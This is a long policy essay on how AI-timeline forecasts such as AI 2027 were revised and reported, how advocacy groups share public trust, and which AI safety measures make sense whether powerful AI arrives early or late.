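*AI 2027* drew complaints before the year in its title was over. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to 2030 that November. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the prediction had collapsed. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled. On 22 November the scenario's authors added a note to its foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

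Marcus had already called the scenario a work of fiction in the spring, so the delay can't have lost the authors his support. Krishnan's reaction is more worrying because he had influence over policy, but it is a single anecdote from a critic. It doesn't show whether Krishnan had trusted the authors before, or whether he stopped listening to them afterwards.

Marcus complained more broadly that the scenario had helped convince Washington that AGI was imminent, and that it served as marketing for the companies racing to build it. If he is right, some of the influence the warning gained went to people who wanted to go faster. Marcus then took a similar risk with his own credibility by declaring that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. Kokotajlo now thinks it more likely than not that it will.

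In December 2025 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten drafts for the team, publicly separated himself from the project. He still agreed with its forecasts and said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that his reasons were basically about public relations, since he was more of a "loose cannon" than the others wanted to be. The team was evidently protecting its reputation, but his departure is poor evidence that its reputation had already suffered.

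### How a revision became a postponed apocalypse

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the turn of the year, and in January news outlets covered it as a story about the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI doom. In Romania, Antena 3 ran *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon"). In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* said that AI's destruction of humanity "is postponed".

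Antena 3, following the Guardian, says the authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence around 2034. The authors replied that such coverage wrongly implied they had once been confident about 2027. They said it also compared the year they had previously considered most likely with a new median or with the new model's output, which are different statistics. They added that many articles treated the forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's more conservative assumptions.

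The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. They also wrote to each publication's contact address, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. These shifts compare medians for the same milestone. A reader who only saw "2027" replaced by "2034" would have thought the two forecasters had been wrong by seven years.

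In April 2026, the forecasters reversed direction and moved their medians earlier for both AGI and the Automated Coder (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at writing software that a company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. This milestone comes before AGI, so its dates shouldn't be read as dates for AGI.

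| Median forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| AGI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – |
| AGI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – |

The April figures for AGI apply the forecasters' statement that those medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

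They gave specific reasons for the April change. AI systems were completing longer and longer coding tasks, and Kokotajlo now thought the length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, because of an impressive new model from Anthropic, from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that their forecasts hadn't changed much, though Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about seven months earlier than in April. They felt somewhat more confident because three different forecasting methods gave similar dates. They also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April.

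In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led Lifland and his colleagues to expect a third milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. The postponement reported in newspapers had lasted about ten months. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as the scenario projected for five months from now.

### Whether the revisions helped or hurt

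The April revision seems to have helped the authors' standing with at least one group of forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline forecast, had thought the scenario far-fetched. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes many of the predictions as "scarily close" to events. In the scenario, for instance, an AI becomes a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to program. Anthropic reported much the same about its Claude Mythos Preview model and restricted access to it. But FutureSearch moved its median for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. The update's writer also admits that a story is hard to score for accuracy because nobody can count how many of its details were right.

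The defence press covered the warnings sympathetically in November. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, and put one expert's admission of error in the headline. The admission evidently didn't stop a specialist outlet from treating the new forecasts as news. Mowshowitz was more critical, writing that many of the people now changing their minds should have done so months earlier, but that past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next.

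These episodes show that the authors still have an audience. Nobody has measured whether legislators or the public trust them more or less than in April 2025. The authors have also been lucky, because AI progress sped up within a year of their most embarrassing headlines. If it had stalled in 2026, their frequent revisions might have looked like excuses.

The November post may also have created a risk. Its title says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all", while the text says this is likely, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. If 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, critics can say the same group was wrong about 2027 twice.

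### Whether a date helps to persuade people

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, thinks timelines are a poor way to persuade people. In her view, they cause panic and lead listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. They can also scare people who want to help without telling them what to do. She thinks her proposal makes sense on any timeline, so she would rather people put their effort into calling their representatives.

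The reception of *AI 2027* gives her some support. Marcus's victory announcement is mostly about the date, and the long technical critique examines only the timelines section. A science blogger who discussed the scenario in January 2026 noticed that other experts criticised its dates most often. He thought this objection was minor and asked whether adding 20 years would make anyone feel much better.

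Her critics replied that most people, including many in government, haven't accepted that powerful AI could arrive within a decade, and that forecasts based on data have helped change this. A specific date can also rouse people who vaguely assume that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done. Both sides can cite the same scenario, since its date probably helped it reach the White House and then gave an adviser there something to be angry about. A campaigner who needs attention has more reason to use a date than one who already has a meeting with a legislator.

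In the discussion of his proposal to chill out in 2028, Valentine asked whether *AI 2027* had given a sincere forecast or a short timeline chosen to frighten people. If the timeline was chosen for effect, he thought, it might be exhausting people and amount to crying wolf. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the paper, answered that he had sincerely believed the timeline was that short. He added that his timeline had lengthened by about a year over the past year, to an even chance by the end of 2028.

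Kokotajlo's record supports him. His stated median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, including when the team began writing the scenario in January 2024. Turner's team had made the same distinction about earthquake forecasters, who lose less trust if they are honest but wrong than if they lie. Kokotajlo could answer the charge convincingly because his earlier forecasts, including those that look bad now, were public.

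Even if he was honest, the public may not have understood him. Another commenter suggested that the authors might have seen only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027 and wanted people to take it seriously. Valentine replied that most people can't keep a 10% chance of catastrophe in mind, and assume instead that it either will or won't happen. Someone else defended warning people about early arrival, but still expected many of them to conclude that experts had confidently predicted it, and to blame the experts later. That commenter wanted somebody to write equally vivid scenarios for later dates, which would at least give the public more than one year to remember.

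### How to state a date in public

The institute could avoid most of the trouble over *AI 2027* by stating its forecast as a range for a clearly defined event. In August Brendan Halstead, who co-writes with Lifland and Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, a 50% chance by January 2029 and a 90% chance by January 2050. If a newspaper will print only one year, the median is a better choice than the most likely year. Because the forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year comes before the median, and an author who leads with the most likely year will more often than not seem to have predicted AI too early.

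A forecast's range can be too wide to guide anyone. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which a legislator could take as a reason to wait. The institute would have to explain why the chance of early arrival justifies acting now, even though AI might arrive much later. It should also say from the start what the forecast assumes. The August dates apply only if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause that delayed AI would not prove them wrong, but this will sound like an excuse if the forecasters mention it only after a pause.

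Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Valentine asked for signs that would be visible by the start of 2028. One commenter suggested watching whether companies commit to building much larger training systems in 2027 and 2028, since a failure to commit would point to slower progress. Another would be encouraged if algorithmic progress slowed despite widespread use of capable coding software.

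Kokotajlo's simplest model can be checked even earlier. In August he estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Those estimates put its arrival in May 2028. They also imply speed-ups of about 3-fold in January 2027, 5-fold in June and 9-fold in November, so anyone could see the forecast going wrong long before 2028.

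The check depends on how reliable the measurements are. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in a survey. If Kokotajlo's other figures stay the same, a starting speed-up of 1.2 times moves the arrival date to about May 2029, and one of 4 times moves it to September 2027. The institute should therefore state which measurement it will use before the results come in.

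Revisions do less damage if people expect them. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter and subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A group that publishes only the revisions that make its warning more urgent will look like an advocate. Each revision should show the old and new figures side by side, for the same milestone and the same statistic, because journalists will otherwise make their own comparisons. The unanswered emails in January suggest that correcting those comparisons afterwards achieves little.

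Most importantly, the request for action shouldn't depend on the date alone. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised his colleagues to say that extinction-level AI might well be more than a decade away. They could still argue for acting now, because it might come sooner, because present choices have lasting consequences, and because the work needs more time than it is getting. Quinnipiac's respondents seem open to such a case, since 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If the institute asks legislators for those standards because companies can't yet show that their systems are safe, it can make the same request in 2028 whether or not powerful AI has arrived.

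## Who pays when one group damages trust that many share?

The institute can give legislators a careful forecast and still lose their confidence because of something another group said. Few legislators know the difference between an institute that tests AI models, a campaign for a pause and a group that blockades offices, and most see them all as people who worry about AI. *Shared trust* is goodwill and reputation that many groups draw on and any one of them can damage. Economists call such a resource a commons, after the village pasture where a herder who adds a cow keeps the gain but shares the loss of grass with all the other herders.

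In the earlier example, one failed claim of certainty cut the legislator's confidence in the speaker from 50% to about 10%. Suppose the speaker was a campaign group, and the legislator thinks there is an even chance that the institute gets its views from the same source, in which case either both are reliable or neither is. His confidence in the institute then falls from 50% to about 30%, even though the institute made no forecast. This is reasonable, because many of these groups do rely on the same few reports.

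### Why each group gains by overstating

Suppose ten groups each start with 10 units of influence. A group that overstates its case gains 3 units through attention and donations, but every group, including that one, loses 1 unit through reduced trust.

| Other groups that overstate | Influence of a group that stays accurate | Influence of a group that overstates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
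| 9 | 1 | 3 |

A group ends up 2 units better off by overstating, whatever the others do. If all ten overstate, each ends up with 3 units instead of 10. Groups with no interest in money or fame can end up with the same result if each believes its own influence does more good than anyone else's.

A group's temptation to overstate depends on how much of the resulting loss it bears. One group's overstatement destroys 10 units of trust in total, and when outsiders spread the blame evenly, that group bears only a tenth of the loss. If outsiders could tell the groups apart well enough for it to bear more than 3 of the 10 units, it would no longer benefit from overstating. It also wouldn't benefit in a field of three groups, because each would bear a third of the loss. The numbers are invented, but the problem probably gets worse as a field grows, and other groups' overstatements probably do less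 harm to a group with a distinct name and record.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest disagreement can do the same damage even if nobody puts their own group first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want the common good, and each acts on their own estimate of whether the step would help. A harmful step then goes ahead if just one person overrates it badly enough, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. One landowner did so in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

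In the model, each estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. Suppose a publicity stunt would discredit the whole field, so that its true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. The chance of that, *p*, is 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* groups goes ahead is

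1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that at least one group goes ahead with the stunt is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. If the stunt were twice as harmful, a single group would go ahead only 2% of the time, but at least one of ten would still do so 21% of the time.

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. But groups that worry about AI read many of the same essays and hire from the same circles, so they probably share some of their errors. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten groups, the 82% risk falls to about 54%, which is still more than three times the risk from one group acting alone.

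### The remedies and the alarms they might silence

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can start by consulting the others, since sharing evidence may settle the disagreement. But consulting takes time, and sometimes the disagreement is about whether to tell people at all.

A group can also set itself a higher bar without talking to the others, by asking what it would think of the act if it knew that every other group had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where the act is as likely to be good as bad, four groups do best if each acts only when its estimate of the act's value is above 1. For the harmful stunt, this threshold cuts the chance that at least one group goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

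Finally, a group can keep its own opinion and let others decide whether it acts. It might follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 until a conference agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

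Here is how much difference the choice of rule makes to the harmful stunt when there are ten groups with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance that the act goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 82% |
| A group needs two others to agree | 20% |
| A group needs a majority to agree | 0.2% |

A majority vote gives much less protection if the groups think alike. When half of the variance is shared, a majority wrongly approves the stunt about 8% of the time.

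Deferring to others can also stop a warning that people need to hear. Suppose a public warning has a true value of +1, but all ten groups tend to underrate it by 2 because they fear embarrassment. Their estimates then centre on −1, as they did for the stunt, so the same table applies. The warning goes out 82% of the time if any group may act alone, but almost never if a majority must agree.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They admit that history may not support their principle, since lone dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues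 answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that Ellsberg might have won an imagined vote that included the public.

Neither answer settles whether the institute should defer, because that depends on how its colleagues already tend to behave. Deference helps a field if its members are too ready to act, but does harm if they are already too ready to keep quiet. People who worry about AI accuse each other of both faults.

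### An attack that critics blamed on a whole movement

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. The FBI says he was carrying a document about the danger AI poses to humanity that included the names and addresses of apparent AI executives and investors (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis.

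The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) at first described the suspect as probably a follower of the campaign group PauseAI. It then added PauseAI's account that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. A moderator had warned him over one ambiguous message. Anyone can join the server, so PauseAI could lose standing because of someone it had never recruited.

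PauseAI condemned the attack and said it would keep to peaceful, lawful advocacy. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worried that such violence would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, said the man had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when the answer was yes.

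Some commentators blamed everyone who warns of extinction. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion piece, traced the violence to the ideas of people such as Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. It accepted that the groups' condemnations seemed sincere, but argued that anyone who truly expects extinction has no good reason to stop at petitions. It also said that no prominent figure had answered this point, but Yudkowsky had done so in 2022, when he argued against breaking ordinary ethical rules in desperation.

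OpenAI's staff disagreed in public about how far to spread the blame. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. TechRadar's *This is not fun and games* reports that he described one extreme of the debate as "Doomers" with a dark view of humanity. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, objected to labeling all critics "Doomers", but softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) reports that Altman asked for calmer rhetoric and wrote that much of the criticism came from sincere concern.

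News reports also grouped the attack with unrelated grievances. Duffy mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman days earlier, where someone left a note opposing data centres. A person who objects to a data centre down the road may never have thought about human extinction, but readers read about both incidents in one story about the anti-AI movement.

The attack doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to the case for slowing AI development. Five months later, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman himself was among those urging caution. We can infer little from this about the damage to the groups making that case, because nobody has published a measure of trust in PauseAI from before and after the attack.

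### A blockade that drew support

Stop AI exists partly because PauseAI protects its reputation. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, met a fellow activist through PauseAI, and that both were interested in direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. The separate name lets attentive outsiders tell the groups apart.

In February 2025 Stop AI members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat in front of them. A jury convicted one of the protesters, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, and in August 2026 she began a seven-day jail sentence. The well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, testified in her defence, and NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes another, David Krueger, saying that she could become the Rosa Parks of AI risk. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* notes that people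 can support her position without supporting her tactics.

Kaufmyn's trial got less attention than the conduct of another Stop AI member. In December 2025 San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI, he disappeared, and the group made national news. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that when the group held a press conference before the trial, Gazetteer was the only outlet that came in response to the press release. Stop AI's current leaders say the group removed its co-founders in 2025 over provocative statements about violence. A group that depends on the press for its reputation will be judged largely by its most alarming member, and removing people afterwards is too late to prevent that.

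### Whether a radical wing helps the moderates

Groups that take drastic action may help more moderate ones. If some activists chain doors, an institute that asks for safety standards looks reasonable by comparison. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have given the moderate wings of movements more credibility in the past. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect.

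*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a moderate group, using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group that used either peaceful marches or radical tactics, such as damaging property and throwing stones at cars. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same in both cases. In the climate experiment, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 points, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 49 to 53.

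The moderate group's gain in support is real but small, at about one-seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. The radical group lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, it lost about four times as much as the moderate group gained. Support for the wider cause did not change.

Radical demands had no such effect on support for the moderates, whether the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use in 15 years or within one. This matters for the payoff table because overstating a forecast makes a group's words more extreme but not its tactics. The experiments give little reason to think that the institute's modest forecast would win more support because another group announced that AI would arrive next year.

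Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, the groups were clearly separate organisations, and nobody tried to persuade participants that they were really one. Opponents of a real movement do try to persuade people of this, as Dossier did after the attack on Altman's home.

Other studies show that one group's effect on another depends heavily on the audience and the tactics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about climate protest. When the press had recently written more about the road-blocking group Last Generation, articles and left-leaning commenters became more favourable to the moderate group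 Fridays for Future, while right-leaning commenters became less favourable. The benefit did not last, and among left-leaning commenters it reversed. An institute that needs votes from both parties could therefore gain support among legislators who already agree with it and lose support among those it has to win over.

Climate Matters' *Study of the month* describes a review which concludes that violent radicals are more likely than nonviolent ones to have a negative effect on moderates. In Simpson's experiment, however, stone-throwing helped the moderate group. People may be less provoked by imaginary stone-throwing in a survey than by a real firebomb at a family's home.

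Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, also by Willer and Feinberg with a colleague, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the protesters' causes. By contrast, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports an experiment in which extreme climate protests increased concern about climate change and turned people against only the activists responsible.

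Even when radicals don't harm the cause, they can take attention away from everyone else. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that Just Stop Oil, a British group, did not turn the public against climate policy and helped make new oil and gas licences a political issue. But in April 2023 the group's small disruptive protests got more coverage than a London climate march with at least a hundred times as many people. Much of the coverage was about the disruption, and nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles about the group used the word "eco-zealots". Berglund and colleagues consider the effect on support for the climate movement ambiguous, and note that surveys around real protests have found only a very small benefit for moderates.

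### Landau-Taylor's critique

Landau-Taylor (2025), a harsher critic, thinks the field's problems go well beyond a few reckless members. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he argues that the people who fear AI most have done more than almost anyone to speed it up. They inspired the founders of the companies they now oppose by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful. He expects the same to happen with governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, he thinks it will fund military AI instead of stopping the research.

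He puts much of this down to urgency. Members agree that something must be done but not on what, so they rush into poorly thought-out schemes. The movement has no agreed position and no way to enforce one, so anyone can draw on its shared money, recruits and reputation. People with smaller worries, such as misinformation, took up the name "AI safety" for its intellectual authority. The original users switched to "AI alignment", and then lost that name too.

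His essay also shows how hard it is for any group in the field to avoid being judged by the others' reputation. He puts PauseAI, several policy institutes and Anthropic's founders in one coalition of "AI Doomers", although he acknowledges that they disagree about safety benchmarks, export controls and treaties.

In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Landau-Taylor sees no point in buying time, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and will handle AI less well later. He would rather people repaired institutions in general. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, a commenter accepts that AI safety leaders have made bad mistakes, including the botched attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023. But the commenter thinks dangerous AI would probably do some limited damage before it could wipe anyone out, and that slower progress would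 leave more time to respond to that warning and to do technical research, which can accumulate even while governments decline.

That is a good answer to his case against delay, but it doesn't address his account of the past. Nobody knows how much later the leading companies would have started without the warnings, so the size of the harm is uncertain. One of his premises, stated in January 2025, was that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but forecasters now have such a reason in METR's findings at Anthropic.

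### When protecting trust becomes understatement

Concern for the field's reputation can also make people say less than they believe. Landau-Taylor calls "pause" a euphemism for forcibly halting research. He points out that Yudkowsky wants AI development to stop until technology has produced far more intelligent humans to do the research, which could take decades or longer, and that Yudkowsky has admitted this part is "not being emphasized very hard in current messaging". A legislator who votes for a pause and then discovers that some of its backers wanted a fifty-year halt may feel deceived, and the mild wording would then have damaged the trust in the field that it was meant to protect.

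Understatement also undermines the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers each privately think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, but nine of them say 10% in public to sound reasonable, and only one says 30%. A legislator who averages their answers gets 12% and mistakes the only candid researcher for an extremist. If the researchers then imagine how their colleagues would vote on a strong public warning, they will expect a clear defeat, though all ten might have voted for it. Bostrom and colleagues note that imagining a vote works well only if people can predict each other's views accurately. An anonymous survey of the ten would easily correct the mistake.

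*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates talk and how open they are to drastic measures. Some readers will conclude from this gap that the advocates don't really believe in the danger. Advocates who hold back because they expect drastic measures to backfire can avoid this impression by saying so.

The institute therefore has good reason to consult other groups before a blockade, a stunt or a campaign that calls disaster certain, since they would also lose trust if it went wrong. It has much less reason to ask their permission before telling a legislator what probability it gives to catastrophe and why. A failed 20% warning lowered the legislator's confidence in the speaker by only 4 points. If he again saw an even chance that the two groups' reliability was linked, so that both were reliable or neither was, his confidence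 in the other group would fall by only 2 points.

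## Which measures make sense whether AI comes early or late?

The institute could avoid much of the dispute over dates by asking legislators only for *no-regret measures*, steps worth taking whether powerful AI arrives early or late. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed some in March 2025 in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter. He expected powerful AI soon, probably within the current presidential term, but he worried about recommending policies that would make sense only if he was right.

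### Clark's two lists

Clark proposed four "no-regret" measures, which he thought would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted outside organisations that measure and test AI models, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. Some of these help institutions notice and handle change, and others help companies build safer technology.

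He also listed three measures that people might want if AI is close but would probably regret if it isn't.

| Measure | Benefit if AI comes soon | What Clark feared if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Less risk from hackers and disloyal staff | Miserable working conditions, slower progress, and companies that later drop strict security because they hate it |
| Mandatory testing by outsiders before release | Independent checks on dangerous models | Friction in development and a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047 bill in 2024 |
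| Loud warnings about specific misuses, perhaps with demonstrations | Policymakers pay attention | A public that stops listening, as in the story of Chicken Little |

Demonstrations carry a further risk on any date, because they can give someone the idea of trying the misuse.

Clark thought the no-regret measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

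A measure can also pass the no-regret test and still be a poor use of money. Suppose economic monitoring costs 1 unit and does 2 units of good whenever AI arrives. An emergency measure also costs 1 unit, but it does 20 units of good if AI arrives early and none otherwise. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the government has an 80% chance of regretting the emergency measure, yet the measure's expected good is 4 units, twice that of monitoring.

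### How the no-regret measures have held up

Outside testing has the best record so far. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Three weeks later METR reported that research at Anthropic had sped up. This is useful to both Erdil and Kokotajlo, because later measurements could just as easily show the acceleration fading as growing.

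Governments and nonprofits have also begun looking for economic measures that suit more than one future. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July workshop where 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations mapped two very different scenarios, then worked backwards to steps worth taking this year in either. A month earlier, the UK Government Office for Science had published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help officials plan without relying on a single forecast.

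Investment in chips and power is harder to defend as a no-regret measure because it may bring AI forward. People who want to delay superintelligence could regret every new data centre. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has a related worry, that a larger stock of computers would let the race restart faster if countries agreed to slow AI development and the agreement later collapsed. Larsen still favours building data centres under certain conditions, including a reliable way to destroy them if the agreement fails. Clark has a stake in this measure because Anthropic needs chips and electricity.

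In August 2026 IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed 23 measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. It used a stricter test than Clark's. Each measure had to

- target only serious and irreversible harms,
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI,
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves small,
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and
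- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Its list includes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. It also includes guidelines for protecting models from theft, which officials would first test in a government facility. That trial would be an inexpensive way to learn how hard it is to work under strict security before imposing it on thousands of engineers.

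IFP adds that doing too little can also cause a backlash, because frightened voters may demand crude measures after an accident. Clark does not discuss this risk, which IFP illustrates with the recent proposal to ban AI data centres.

### Whether the regrettable measures caused a backlash

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, so the backlash that worried Clark weakened and delayed regulation but did not stop it.

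Since 2023, China has required security assessments before the release of many public-facing AI models. The assessments mostly cover content and security rather than catastrophic risk, and Chinese companies have little freedom to protest, so China's example shows only that mandatory testing is workable. The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code, which gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Four months is too short to judge whether enforcement will turn companies against the rules.

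The United States did get a backlash, although its scheme is officially voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the framework secret, which De Mooy (2026) criticizes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

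After seeing what happened to Anthropic that month, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, reportedly giving Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days.

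PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. Much of the anger was about unpredictability. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to the lack of published criteria, fixed timelines and a clear legal basis. Clark's fear was therefore partly right, but he seems to have underestimated how much the reaction depends on a rule's design. The American scheme is also an imperfect test, because government officials review the models in secret, whereas Clark had independent testers in mind.

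Voluntary measures have provoked less resistance, but companies can weaken them. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

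Earlier that month OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but agreed that they don't meet Altman's pledge. One evaluator, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI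 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

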